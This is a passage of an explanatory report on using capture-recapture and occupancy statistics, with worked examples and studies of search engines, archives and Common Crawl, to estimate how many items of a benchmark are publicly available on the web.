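Lawrence and Giles (1999), in *Accessibility of Information on the Web*, later estimated the size of the web without using overlap. They tried 3.6 million random internet addresses in February 1999 and estimated that there were 2.8 million public web servers. They crawled 2,500 of these and found an average of 289 pages on each, which implies about 800 million pages on the web. If the web was doubling every year, as a forecast from 1997 predicted, 320 million pages in December 1997 would have grown to about 720 million by February 1999, and 200 million to about 450 million. The count of 800 million therefore fits the estimate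 of 320 million better. But a few enormous sites can distort the average, and the growth rate is uncertain, so the comparison cannot rule out Dobra and Fienberg's estimate of at least 520 million for 1997, which allowed for dependence.

Researchers have since used the method for narrower populations. Khabsa and Giles estimated that the web held 114 million scholarly documents in English by comparing the citations that Google Scholar and Microsoft Academic Search listed for 150 papers. In *About the size of Google Scholar* (2014), Orduña-Malea, Ayllón and colleagues object that the papers came from among the most cited in each field, and that the reported size of Microsoft's index varied by source, from 40 to 49 million documents.

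The estimate also seems to use the wrong denominator. Orduña-Malea and colleagues report that the shared citations were 41.8% of all the citations in either engine, and dividing the English part of Microsoft's index, 47.8 million documents, by 0.418 gives 114 million. The Lincoln-Petersen formula instead divides by the share of Google Scholar's citations that Microsoft also had, about 44%, which gives 109 million. The error is small here because Google Scholar had about nine-tenths of Microsoft's citations. It would be larger for two sources that each held many items the other lacked.

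### Public, private or missed

No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to count a benchmark's public items, so the application described here combines established methods.

A benchmark is easier to study than the web in two ways. The auditor has the full list of items and can search for every one, so they don't need random queries that favour some pages over others. The auditor also doesn't need to know how many pages a source holds, because they count the items found in it directly. Two sources overlap on an item if both hold it, even on different pages.

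The list also changes what the auditor is trying to find out. Lawrence and Giles did not know how many pages existed, whereas an auditor knows that a benchmark has, say, 1,000 items but not how many of them are public. An item that neither source holds may be private, or it may be on a page that both sources missed.

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they survey ponds for frogs. A volunteer who hears no frogs may be at a pond without any, or may have come on a quiet night. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues separate the two possibilities with a model that has two kinds of parameter (*Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, 2002). The occupancy probability, ψ (psi), is the chance that the species lives at a site. The detection probability, *p*, is the chance that a survey detects the species at a site where it lives, and *p* can be the same for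 every survey or differ between them.

Repeated surveys make it possible to estimate both. Suppose surveyors visit a site three times and detect the species only on the second visit. The species must live there, and the probability of this record is ψ(1 − *p*)*p*(1 − *p*), if *p* is the same each time. If they never detect the species, either it lives there and all three surveys missed it, with probability ψ(1 − *p*)³, or it does not live there, with probability 1 − ψ. The probability of a record with no detections is the sum of these two. Multiplying the probabilities for all the sites gives the probability of the whole set of records, and the estimates are the values of ψ and *p* that maximize it.

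MacKenzie and colleagues tried the model on records from volunteers who listened for frogs and toads at wetlands in Maryland. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34%. The model estimated that the toads lived at 49% of the sites, with a standard error of 13 percentage points. Volunteers heard spring peepers, a small and noisy frog, at 83% of sites, and the model's estimate was 85%. The correction was much larger for American toads because volunteers often missed them.

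For a benchmark, each item is a site, a site is occupied if its item is public, and each source is a survey. ψ is then the share of items that are public, and *p* is the share of public items that a source covers. Each source needs its own *p*, since a search engine and an archive are unlikely to have the same coverage.

### A worked example

Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 items. Source A holds 300 of them, source B holds 200, and 150 are in both.

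| Search result | Items | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|
| In both | 150 | ψ × *p*A × *p*B |
| Only in A | 150 | ψ × *p*A × (1 − *p*B) |
| Only in B | 50 | ψ × (1 − *p*A) × *p*B |
| In neither | 650 | ψ × (1 − *p*A) × (1 − *p*B) + (1 − ψ) |

B holds 150 of A's 300 items, so *p*B is 50%. A holds 150 of B's 200, so *p*A is 75%. The chance that both miss a public item is 25% × 50%, or 12.5%, so the 350 distinct items found are about 87.5% of the public ones. The estimate is therefore 400 public items, or 40% of the benchmark. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives the same answer, 300 × 200 / 150, and Chapman's gives 399.7.

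Of the 650 items that neither source holds, about 50 are therefore public and 600 are private. The auditor can't tell which 50, so each of the 650 has about an 8% chance of being public (50 / 650).

The standard formula for the variance, which Webster and Kemp quote, gives a standard deviation of about 11 items. If the assumptions hold, the number of public items is probably between 377 and 423. This range widens quickly as coverage falls. In the next table, 400 of the 1,000 items are public, both sources have the same coverage, and the counts are the averages expected from independent sources.

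| Coverage of each source | Items in each | Items in both | Different items found | Chapman's estimate | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 300 | 399 | 39 |
| 30% | 120 | 36 | 204 | 395 | 89 |
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 76 | 335 | 241 |

At 10% coverage, the whole estimate depends on four shared items. With three it would be 419, and with five it would be 279.

MacKenzie and colleagues found a similar limit in computer simulations. With two surveys, the estimates looked reasonable only if each survey had at least a 50% chance of detecting the species, while with five surveys, 30% was enough. When detection was poor, estimated occupancy sometimes moved towards 100%. Their simulations had 20 to 60 sites, so a benchmark with hundreds of public items can probably manage with lower coverage, as the 30% row suggests. But much the same limit applies to a benchmark with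 only 50 public items.

More sources also let the auditor check the model. Two sources give three independent counts, and the model has three unknowns (ψ, *p*A and *p*B), so it nearly always fits perfectly, even if the sources are strongly dependent. The fit fails only when the estimate is larger than the benchmark. If A and B each held 300 of the 1,000 items and shared only 60, the formula would give 1,500 public items, and the auditor would know something was wrong. Three sources give seven independent counts for four unknowns, which leaves three to test the fit.

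### Wrong matches and many copies

MacKenzie and colleagues assume that surveyors never record a species where it is absent. In *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, Miller and colleagues (2011) note that such false detections had received less attention than missed ones. In a text search, a false detection is a match with an unrelated page.

In the worked example, suppose that 30 private items match unrelated pages in A but nothing in B. A's count rises to 330 while the overlap stays at 150, so the estimated number of public items rises from 400 to 440. The increase is more than 30 because the false matches also make B look less complete than it is.

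Missed matches do less damage if they are random. If the search of B misses one copy in ten, B's count falls to 180 and the overlap to 135, so B's coverage looks lower, but the estimate is still 400. If both searches miss the same items, however, for example because their only public copies are translations, the estimate leaves those items out. An auditor choosing between a strict and a loose matching rule should therefore usually prefer the strict one for this purpose, provided it does not exclude a whole class of copies.

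The number of copies is harder to account for. Royle and Nichols (2003), in *Estimating Abundance from Repeated Presence–Absence Data or Point Counts*, point out that a species is easier to detect where it is common. If a surveyor has a chance *r* of noticing each animal, the chance of noticing at least one of *k* animals is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*. The same formula applies to an item with *k* copies on the web, if a source captures each page independently. The Wayback Machine held 17% of the pages in the search engine sample described earlier. At that rate, it would capture 17% of the items with one copy, 61% of those with five, and 84% of those with ten.

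Copying therefore raises a source's coverage of items well above its coverage of pages, which helps the auditor. But it also makes some items much more likely to be captured than others. A question that dozens of quiz sites have copied is likely to be in both sources, while one that appears on a single revision page is likely to be in neither. Two sources can then overlap more than chance would suggest, even if their crawlers choose pages independently.

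## What goes wrong when the sources are not independent

When widely copied questions turn up in both sources and rare ones in neither, the sources are dependent: an item in one of them is more likely than other public items to be in the other. The odds ratio measures this. It uses four counts of public items:

odds ratio = (in both × in neither) / (only in A × only in B)

A ratio of 1 means that the sources are independent. A ratio above 1 means that the dependence is positive, so the sources tend to hold and miss the same items. A ratio below 1 means that it is negative, so each source tends to hold items the other lacks.

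Rearranging the formula gives the number of public items that both sources missed:

missed items = odds ratio × (only in A × only in B) / (in both)

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is this formula with an odds ratio of 1. If the true ratio is 3, the sources missed three times as many items as the estimate implies. Positive dependence therefore makes the estimate too low, and negative dependence makes it too high. The auditor cannot calculate the ratio from the two sources alone, because it depends on the number of public items in neither source, which is what the auditor is trying to estimate. *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) shows that every feasible level of dependence fits the counts from two sources equally well.

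### Shared rules and inputs

Crawlers that follow links and obey robots.txt tend to miss the same pages. This happened with early search engines, and again recently when news sites blocked crawlers. Pages behind a login do not bias the estimate, because it is not meant to include them.

Dependence is stronger still when one source supplies another. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, study lists of drug users where one source may refer people to another, as when a court sends someone to a treatment centre. They call such people "precaptured" and compare them to fish that a researcher moves straight from the first net to the second. Their presence on both lists can't be used to estimate how many people are on neither. The same is true of a web page that an archive saved because its crawler got the address from a search engine.

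Two crawls by the same organisation can be dependent for a similar reason. Paris and colleagues note that a crawler may keep returning to the same parts of the web if it always starts from the same addresses.

### Unequal visibility

Unequal visibility alone can cause a large error. Suppose 400 items are public, half on prominent pages and half on obscure ones. Two sources each hold 75% of the prominent items and 25% of the obscure ones, and they are independent within each half. Each source then holds 200 items, and on average they share 125. The estimate is 320 (200 × 200 / 125), which is 80 too low. The odds ratio between the sources is 2.8.

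The error grows as the gap in visibility between prominent and obscure items widens. If each source holds 90% of the prominent items and 10% of the obscure ones, each still holds 200 items in total, but the estimate falls to 244 and the odds ratio rises to about 21.

An auditor can remove this error if they can tell the two groups apart. In the first case, separate estimates for the prominent and obscure items correctly give 200 each. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops this idea for lists of people. Its method allows the chance of capture to vary with recorded characteristics, provided that two of the lists are independent among people who share those characteristics. For a benchmark, the characteristics could be an item's subject, its age or the exam it came from. The number of sites that have copied the item probably matters more, but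 the auditor can't observe that directly.

### A site that admits one crawler and blocks another

Reddit is a likely cause of negative dependence. On 1 July 2024 it changed its robots.txt file to prohibit all crawling, and Microsoft told Android Authority (2024) that Bing had stopped crawling the site as a result. The restrictions did not apply to Google, which had a licensing deal with Reddit reportedly worth $60 million a year (SiliconANGLE, *Reddit blocks Bing, several other search engines from indexing its platform*, 2024). Reddit said the change was unrelated to the deal. A test question posted only on Reddit that August could therefore be in Google's index but not in Bing's.

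Blocking one source from Reddit biases the estimate only if the other source holds a different share of the Reddit items than of the rest. Suppose that 100 of 400 public items are only on Reddit, and that source B holds none of these but 150 of the other 300. If source A holds half of each group, it has 200 items and shares 75 with B, so the estimate is 400, which is correct. If A instead holds 80% of the Reddit items and 40% of the rest, it still has 200 items but shares only 60 with B. The estimate then rises to 500, and the odds ratio is about 0.5.

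Reddit can have the opposite effect on a different pair of sources. It has since blocked the Wayback Machine too, so newer Reddit posts tend to be missing from both the Archive and Bing.

### Testing independence where the total is known

An auditor can calculate the odds ratio directly for a known set of pages. McCown and Nelson's 2006 sample of search results is such a set, because they recorded the share of pages in neither the engine's cache nor the Internet Archive. They did not test whether the cache and the archive were independent. The calculation below is new and uses only their published percentages.

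For Yahoo, 39.3% of the sampled pages were in both the cache and the Archive, 1.8% were only in the Archive, and 47.7% were only in the cache. If the two were independent, the share in neither would be 1.8 × 47.7 / 39.3, or 2.2%. The observed share was 11.2%, which is 5.1 times the predicted share, and this ratio is the odds ratio.

| Search engine | In both | Only in the Archive | Only in the cache | In neither, predicted | In neither, observed | Odds ratio |
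|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 40.7% | 3.7% | 50.3% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 1.2 |
| MSN | 51.1% | 1.1% | 43.7% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 4.4 |
| Yahoo | 39.3% | 1.8% | 47.7% | 2.2% | 11.2% | 5.1 |
| Ask | 9.2% | 36.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 54.5% | 46 |

All four ratios are above 1, but Google's is close enough that chance could explain the difference from 1. Ask's is the least precise, because it depends on the 0.3% of pages that were only in the cache, or about 16 of the 5,200 sampled. Chance alone could put Ask's ratio anywhere from about 28 to 77.

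The mismatch between McCown and Nelson's two counts of cached pages also affects the ratios. The main count and the cross-tabulation differ most for Google (80.5% against 91.0%) and less for Yahoo (80.2% against 87.0%) and MSN (93.2% against 94.8%). If the main count is right, the cross-tabulation lists some uncached pages as cached, and the ratios depend on whether those pages were in the Archive. Google's ratio could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.4, Yahoo's from 0.9 to 9.6, and MSN's from 1.7 to 6.3, while Ask's would still be far above 1. The evidence for positive dependence is therefore good for MSN and Ask but weaker for Google and Yahoo.

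Opt-out rules may explain part of the dependence between MSN and the Archive. McCown and Nelson found that 2% of ordinary web pages carried a "noarchive" tag, a request that crawlers not keep a copy, and nearly all of these tags applied to every crawler. If all those pages were missing from both sources, they would account for about half of the 4.1% that MSN and the Archive both missed. Without them, MSN's odds ratio would be about 2.2.

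A high ratio matters less when coverage is high. MSN's cache and the Archive together held 96% of the sample, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is only 3% too low. The estimate is 9% too low for Yahoo and less than half the true total for Ask, whose cache was nearly empty.

The study of news stories described earlier provides a second test. Of 4,116 stories, 102 were in both the Wayback Machine and another archive, 2,161 were only in the Wayback Machine, 6 were only in another archive, and 1,847 were in no archive. The odds ratio is about 14.5, but it depends heavily on the 6 stories found only in another archive. The age of the stories probably explains some of the association, since archives had missed far more of the older ones.

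Neither test matches an auditor's situation exactly. The 2006 sample left out pages too obscure for any search engine, so the odds ratio for the whole web would probably be higher.

### The 1,000-item benchmark again

In the invented benchmark of 1,000 items, 150 items were in both sources, 150 only in A and 50 only in B. The number of missed items is therefore 50 times the odds ratio (150 × 50 / 150 = 50).

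| Odds ratio | Public items missed | Public items in total | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 375 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 50 | 400 | 40% |
| 2 | 100 | 450 | 45% |
| 5 | 250 | 600 | 60% |
| 10 | 500 | 850 | 85% |
| 13 | 650 | 1,000 | 100% |

With a ratio like Yahoo's, the public share is about 60%, not 40%. The ratio cannot exceed 13, because at 13 every item is public. But an estimate of the number of animals or web pages can grow indefinitely as the assumed ratio rises.

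### Adding a third source

A third source, C, reveals some of the items missing from both A and B. If C holds 80 such items, then at least 80 are missing, whereas the estimate assuming independence was 50. The odds ratio between A and B must therefore be at least 1.6 (80 / 50).

Analysts usually fit a log-linear model, in which the logarithm of each expected count is the sum of a baseline, one term for each source, and interaction terms for sources that tend to hold the same items. With two sources, the only interaction term is the logarithm of the odds ratio. The model then has four terms but only three observed counts, so the analyst has to set the interaction to zero, which assumes independence. With three sources, there are eight terms, including an interaction for each pair and one for all three together, but only seven counts, so analysts conventionally drop the three-way term.

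Dropping the three-way interaction assumes that the odds ratio between A and B is the same among the items C holds as among those it lacks. The auditor can calculate the ratio for the items in C, because C reveals those that A and B both missed, and then apply it to the rest. Jones and colleagues quote the statistician Richard Cormack, who called this assumption an "act of faith".

Jones and colleagues show how much an estimate can depend on what is assumed about the dependence between lists. Their three lists of problem drug users in England, from treatment, arrests and probation, contain 192,551 people. Among those on probation, the odds ratio between treatment and arrest is about 3.5. Applying that ratio to people not on probation gives a total of 927,000, which would be 2.7% of adults aged 15 to 64, a figure experts considered infeasible. Assuming instead that treatment and arrest are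 independent among people not on probation gives 404,000. Two other models give 288,000 and 373,000. All four models fit the seven observed counts perfectly, so the counts give no basis for choosing among them. Adding a fourth list did not help, because the best-fitting model then gave 1.6 million.

Analysts often choose between log-linear models using a score such as the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra terms. Zhang and colleagues object that the score can only compare how well models fit the items that at least one source found. It provides no information about how the sources behave on the items they all missed.

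Log-linear models leave large gaps between the totals they estimate. In a simulated population of 200,000, no log-linear model gave a total between 310,000 and 860,000, although every total in that range fitted the data as well as the models' estimates did. An auditor who sees only those estimates might conclude that the totals in between do not fit the data.

An older remedy is to merge sources known to be dependent. This makes sense for two archives that share a crawler, but it leaves fewer sources for testing the rest.

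### Dobra and Fienberg's estimate of the web

Lawrence and Giles assumed independence when they estimated that the web had 320 million pages in 1997. Dobra and Fienberg obtained their data and found clear evidence against that assumption. The six search engines had found 49,416 different pages between them, but only seven of the 15 Lincoln-Petersen estimates, one for each pair of engines, were above that number. The other eight implied that there were no more pages than the engines had already found.

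Dobra and Fienberg replaced independence with a model that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch had devised for intelligence and attainment tests. In Rasch's version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the chance that an engine holds a page depends on how easy the page is to find and how much of the web the engine covers:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θ + β

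*p* is the probability that the engine holds the page, θ (theta) is the page's ease of capture, and β (beta) is the engine's reach. The model assumes that θ follows a normal distribution across pages, and that engines are independent among pages with the same θ.

The model estimated that about 184,000 pages matched the queries, nearly four times as many as the engines had found. HotBot's estimated coverage of the web fell from 34% to 14%. Because HotBot reported having 110 million pages, the estimate for the whole web rose to 788 million, about 2.5 times the original, with a 95% interval of 742 to 856 million.

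That interval is too narrow because it ignores uncertainty about HotBot's reported size and about the model. The model allows for unequal visibility, which can only produce positive dependence, but Dobra and Fienberg also saw signs of negative dependence. The total of 788 million pages also looks high, because yearly doubling would have raised it to nearly 1.8 billion by February 1999, when a rough estimate put the number at 800 million. The original estimate of 320 million was probably too low, but the correct figure may well be less than 2.5 times as large.

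### A lower bound

Some estimators aim only for a minimum. The best known is a bound that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1987. Let *f*₁ be the number of items found in exactly one source and *f*₂ the number found in exactly two. With *t* sources of similar coverage, the expected number of missed items is at least about

((*t* − 1) / *t*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Items found only once are more like the missed items than items found many times are, so if many items appear once and few appear twice, many others were probably missed. The bound holds even if some items are much easier to find than others, and when all items are equally easy to find, it equals the expected number missed.

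In the earlier example, with 200 prominent and 200 obscure items, the bound for two sources is 320 public items, the same as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. A third source with the same coverage raises it to 350. The true number is 400, so both bounds are correct but well short of it.

Chao's bound requires sources that are independent for any given item. Negative dependence can make the bound too high, because items that one source holds and another blocks increase *f*₁. In the Reddit example, the two-source formula gives more than 500 public items when there are 400. The formula also overstates the minimum when the sources have very different coverage. For two such sources, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate gives a better minimum, provided there is no negative dependence.

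More data may not turn the minimum into an exact figure. In *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, Farcomeni and Tardella (2012) leave the distribution of capture probabilities unspecified. They show that their estimates of the undetected share converge to the highest lower bound the data can support, which may be below the true share.

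### Models that fit equally well and disagree

To turn a minimum into an estimate, an analyst has to assume how visibility varies between items. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that the data may not be enough to test that assumption, because reasonable models can predict almost identical observations from populations of very different sizes, even in very large samples.

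In one example in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004), researchers try to catch animals on five occasions, and the chance of capture varies between animals. Link models this variation in two ways, with a logit-normal distribution and with a beta distribution. Both predict that 38% of the captured animals will be caught exactly once, 23% twice and about 10% all five times, and the other shares agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But if the researchers catch 100 animals, the logit-normal distribution implies that they missed 83, while the beta distribution implies that they missed 156.

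The disagreement is smaller, but does not disappear, in another of Link's examples, where no animal is almost impossible to catch. Every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once in six occasions. Two distributions still predict exactly the same data, with 15 missed animals per 100 caught under one and 22 under the other.

Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied with a general criterion for when a family of models determines the population size. Link had already accepted that some families do, including the beta distributions. But an auditor still has to choose a family, and has no obvious reason to expect the visibility of test questions to follow a beta distribution rather than a logit-normal one. The same objection applies to Dobra and Fienberg's normal distribution of θ.

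### Reporting a range

The data cannot determine how dependent the sources are, but an auditor can set limits on the dependence and report every total within them. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this approach. The auditor sets the lowest and highest plausible odds ratios for each pair of sources, calculates the total at each limit, and widens the resulting range to allow for chance. With three or more sources, the total must fall within the range for every pair.

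Sun and colleagues applied their approach to three lists of people who inject drugs in Brussels, which together named 306 people. Log-linear models using all three lists gave totals from 370 to 880. One pair of lists, assumed to be independent, gave an estimate of 272, fewer than the number of people already on the three lists. Sun and colleagues expected positive dependence, partly because treatment centres and needle exchanges had helped to recruit people for one of the lists. One of their two methods gave a 95% interval of 425 to 617 for odds ratios between 1 and 3, and 454 to 1,284 for odds ratios between 1 and 10.

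*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) takes a simpler approach to lists of people killed in Kosovo. It repeats the estimate for a series of odds ratios and reports each total, so readers can choose the ratio they find credible.

The searches found 350 public items in the invented benchmark, or 35%, and this count involves no assumption about dependence. If the sources are independent or positively dependent, the estimate is at least 400. If the odds ratio is at most 5, the estimate is at most 600. Allowing two standard deviations for chance widens this range to about 377–697, or roughly 38% to 70% of the benchmark.

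An auditor must justify the upper limit on the odds ratio separately, and published ratios vary too much to give a standard value. Auditors can measure the ratio for their own sources by collecting questions known to be public, for example from exam sites that neither source helped them find, and counting how many are in both sources, in each one alone, and in neither. Some of these questions should come from obscure pages, or the measured ratio will probably be too low. An auditor who cannot justify a limit below 13 can report a minimum for how much of this benchmark is public, but cannot rule out that all of it is.

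## Estimating a crawl's coverage from its own repeated visits

Two crawls by the same crawler can also serve as sources A and B. An auditor can get these easily because Common Crawl keeps its old monthly crawls available. But the population of pages is not closed, so a small overlap may mean either that each crawl covers little or that many pages disappeared between crawls. In their March 2026 paper, Paris and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing many crawls made different lengths of time apart.

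### The urn model

The model represents the web as an urn containing *N* addresses. Before each crawl, some of the addresses disappear and the same number of new ones replace them. The crawler then draws *M* addresses at random. The two unknowns are coverage, *c* = *M* / *N*, and persistence, α, the share of addresses that survive from one crawl to the next.

Consider an address in the first crawl. The probability that it still exists *k* crawls later is α^*k*, and if it does, the later crawl captures it with probability *c*. The expected share of the first crawl's addresses that are also in the later one is therefore

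*g*(*k*) = *c* × α^*k*

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

log *g*(*k*) = log *c* + *k* × log α

An analyst can calculate *g* for every pair of crawls, plot its logarithm against the time between them, and fit a line whose slope gives persistence. The intercept gives coverage because it represents the overlap between two independent crawls made at the same moment. Nobody can observe this overlap, but it would be a fraction *c* of each crawl's addresses, since each crawl captures a fraction *c* of all addresses.

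Suppose that crawls one year apart share 40% of their addresses and crawls two years apart share 32%. The extra year reduces the overlap by a fifth, so persistence is 80% a year. Two crawls made at the same time would therefore share 40% / 0.8 = 50% of their addresses, so coverage is 50%. The Lincoln-Petersen formula, applied to two crawls a year apart, would give 40%.

### Fifteen crawls of German universities

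Paris and colleagues fitted the line to the German Academic Web, a series of crawls that start from the websites of about 150 German universities. They used 15 crawls, made roughly every six months from December 2013 to December 2021. Each crawl followed links from the starting pages, level by level, and stopped after about 100 million records.

The line explained 95% of the variation in the logarithms of the overlaps. Its intercept gave an estimate of 46% for coverage, and its slope gave an estimate of 73% a year for persistence. At that rate, half the addresses disappear in 2.2 years (log 0.5 / log 0.73), close to the two-year half-life that Wallace Koehler found in an earlier study of individual pages.

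They also fitted a separate line for each starting crawl. The lines were roughly parallel, but their intercepts rose over the years. Either the crawler had become more efficient or there were fewer addresses for it to find, and the overlaps cannot show which.

The two estimates imply that a long series of crawls holds far more than any one of them. Let *P* be the chance that every crawl misses a new address. The first crawl misses it with probability 1 − *c*, after which it either disappears or faces the next crawl in the same position as before:

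*P* = (1 − *c*) × (1 − α + α*P*)

Persistence of 73% a year is about 85% per half-year. With coverage of 46%, *P* is about 15%, whereas a single crawl misses 54%. This calculation extends the model and assumes, as the model does, that every address is equally easy to capture.

In the urn model, an address has disappeared once the crawler stops coming across it, so the persistence figure of 73% does not mean that 27% of pages go offline each year. A page can stay online long after the last link to it has gone. At a constant rate of 73%, only 4% of pages would remain after ten years. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the Pew Research Center, which found that 38% of the pages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible by October 2023, so 62% were still there. The two samples also differ, and a constant rate of loss poorly describes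 a mixture of short-lived and long-lived pages.

### A crawler that keeps returning to the same pages

The model treats each crawl as a random sample. Paris and colleagues acknowledge that real crawls are not random, since a crawler that works outwards from home pages favours well-connected pages. If it favours the same pages every time, its crawls share more addresses than random samples would, and the intercept is too high.

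The size of this error depends on how much pages differ in their chance of capture. If each page has its own chance *p*, the same in every crawl, true coverage is the mean of *p*. But the expected overlap between two simultaneous crawls is

(mean of *p*²) / (mean of *p*)

which is larger than the mean of *p* unless all pages have the same chance. Take the earlier population in which half the items have a 75% chance of capture and half have a 25% chance. Coverage is 50%, but the intercept would be 62.5%. With chances of 90% and 10%, coverage is still 50% and the intercept would be 82%.

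Paris and colleagues include a term for this problem, the crawler bias coefficient *R*. It is the ratio of a pair's actual overlap to the overlap that random sampling would give, so a value above 1 indicates a crawler that revisits the same parts of the web. They estimate *R* from the pair's distance above or below the fitted line, which can identify an unusual pair of crawls but not a bias that all the pairs share. If every pair overlaps 1.5 times as much as random samples would, the whole line moves up and the intercept becomes 1.5*c*, but each pair stays as close to the line as before. The good fit therefore does not rule out a shared bias.

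They therefore advise reading the 46% as coverage "weighted by the crawl configuration", not as coverage of every reachable address. The formula above gives the most weight to the pages that the crawler captures most often, so the 46% is the chance that a page of the kind this crawler usually captures appears in a given crawl. A revision sheet at the edge of a university's site probably has a lower chance of appearing.

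The method also needs several crawls, and the number of reachable addresses has to stay roughly constant during each one. *N* includes only addresses that the crawler's rules allow it to collect, so repeated visits provide no information about sites that block it.

It also counts addresses rather than text. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compares two generations of text collections from South Slavic websites and finds that the percentage of shared texts was roughly 1.3 plus 1.2 times the percentage of shared addresses. Collections that shared 20% of their addresses would share about 26% of their texts. Some text evidently moves to a new address, so a test question may still be online after the page where it first appeared is gone.

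### A stable core and a changing shell

A follow-up from July 2026 provides a better test of whether all addresses behave alike. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), by Michael Paris, Hande Celikkanat and Luca Foppiano of Common Crawl, adds a second measurement, the discovery curve. This is the number of different addresses in *T* successive crawls combined. It climbs steeply at first and then settles to a steady slope. In the long run, the share of each crawl that no earlier crawl had captured is

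(1 − α) / (1 − α + α*c*)

With the March estimates for the German crawls, this is about 27%.

The discovery curve and the overlaps both depend on two unknowns, persistence and coverage. If the urn model is right, fitting either the curve or the overlaps should give the same estimates. A disagreement means that some addresses are easier to capture or last longer than others, and the straight line can hide these differences.

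Paris, Celikkanat and Foppiano applied both measurements to 51 Common Crawl crawls from 2020 to 2025, counting domains (site names such as example.org) instead of individual addresses. The fit to the overlaps gave clearly higher values for persistence and coverage than the fit to the discovery curve. This is because domains that return in crawl after crawl dominate the overlaps, while the discovery curve depends mostly on domains seen for the first time.

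They then divided the urn into two parts. Members of the core never disappear and are in every crawl, while members of the shell come and go as in the original model. Both fits now put the core at about 40% of domains. They still differed on the coverage of the shell, which suggests that the shell is itself a mixture. For the German crawls from 2013 to 2019, this time counting addresses, the core was 6%, and the shell had persistence of 0.62 and coverage of 0.51. (The 0.62 is not comparable with the earlier 73%, because it leaves out the core and, by the paper's definition, runs from crawl to crawl instead of year to year.)

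On these figures, one German crawl holds the 6% in the core and 51% of the other 94%, or about 54% of the reachable addresses, compared with 46% from the straight-line fit. A core makes the overlap level off over time instead of falling towards zero, so a straight line fitted to the overlap's logarithms starts too low. Unequal persistence therefore lowers the intercept, but unequal visibility raises it, and either percentage is only a rough guide unless an auditor knows which effect is stronger.

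*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* estimates that Common Crawl captures about 78% of domains, counting a domain as captured if the crawl fetches at least one page from it. A crawl could therefore capture 78% of the world's exam sites and hold very few of their questions.

### Why Common Crawl has no single share of the web

Allison (2025), in *CC as % of the web?*, asked Common Crawl's mailing list what percentage of the web the crawl contains. Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places". Servers now generate many pages on request, according to the visitor's country, cookies and search terms, so the number of possible pages is unlimited. Rich Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, called the web "fractally infinite" and described each crawl as a sample taken from the top of the list of known addresses. Skrenta added that crawling more aggressively can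 lead a crawler into an endless supply of useless pages.

An earlier thread, *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* (Behrendt, 2022), turned to narrower questions that can be answered, such as how many of the pages in a site's own site map the crawl holds. But Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, pointed out that site maps were available for only about 12 million of the more than 30 million domains it crawled, and that site owners do not always keep them up to date. He also gave the example of YouTube, where the crawl held a few hundred thousand pages, a tiny fraction of the total.

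Large sites matter here because many benchmarks are on them. *ClueWeb22* (2022), the paper on a research collection of ten billion web pages, reports that in 2021 Common Crawl introduced limits of 25 million addresses per domain and 150,000 per host (a full site name, such as blog.example.org). A code-hosting site with hundreds of millions of pages on one host would reach the host limit with only a small sample of its pages, so a given crawl could easily miss a benchmark's repository.

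An auditor needs only the share of a benchmark's public items that a crawl contains. The urn model could also estimate this share, with items in place of addresses. But the model assumes constant coverage, which looks doubtful for GSM8K because its measured share changed sharply between consecutive crawls.

### Current size, revisits and overlap

Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl contains 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. The 12 crawls up to then ranged from 1.97 to 2.3 billion pages. Each crawl revisits some known pages. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, report that 0.7 billion of the August crawl's 2.14 billion pages came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Roughly two-thirds of the pages therefore came from addresses that at least one earlier crawl had visited.

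Consecutive crawls nevertheless have few pages in common. *ClueWeb22* includes a comparison of two from 2022, counting only pages that the crawler fetched successfully:

| | July 2022 | August 2022 | In both | Share of August's also in July's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 3.1 billion | 2.6 billion | 104 million | 4% |
| Domains | 37.2 million | 38.7 million | 31.5 million | 81% |

The crawler returned to the same sites but fetched different pages. Common Crawl publishes overlaps as Jaccard similarity, the number of addresses in both crawls divided by the number in at least one. For these two months, it is just under 2%. Common Crawl notes that overlaps in exact content are about as small as the 1% error in its counting method.

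The overlap is low partly by design. Common Crawl's chief technology officer, Greg Lindahl, explains that the crawler estimates how quickly each page changes and fetches slowly changing pages less and less often, which leaves more time for new and frequently changing pages (Common Crawl, 2026). The latest crawl can therefore contain far fewer of a site's pages than Common Crawl has collected over the years. Common Crawl is testing an index that shows both numbers.

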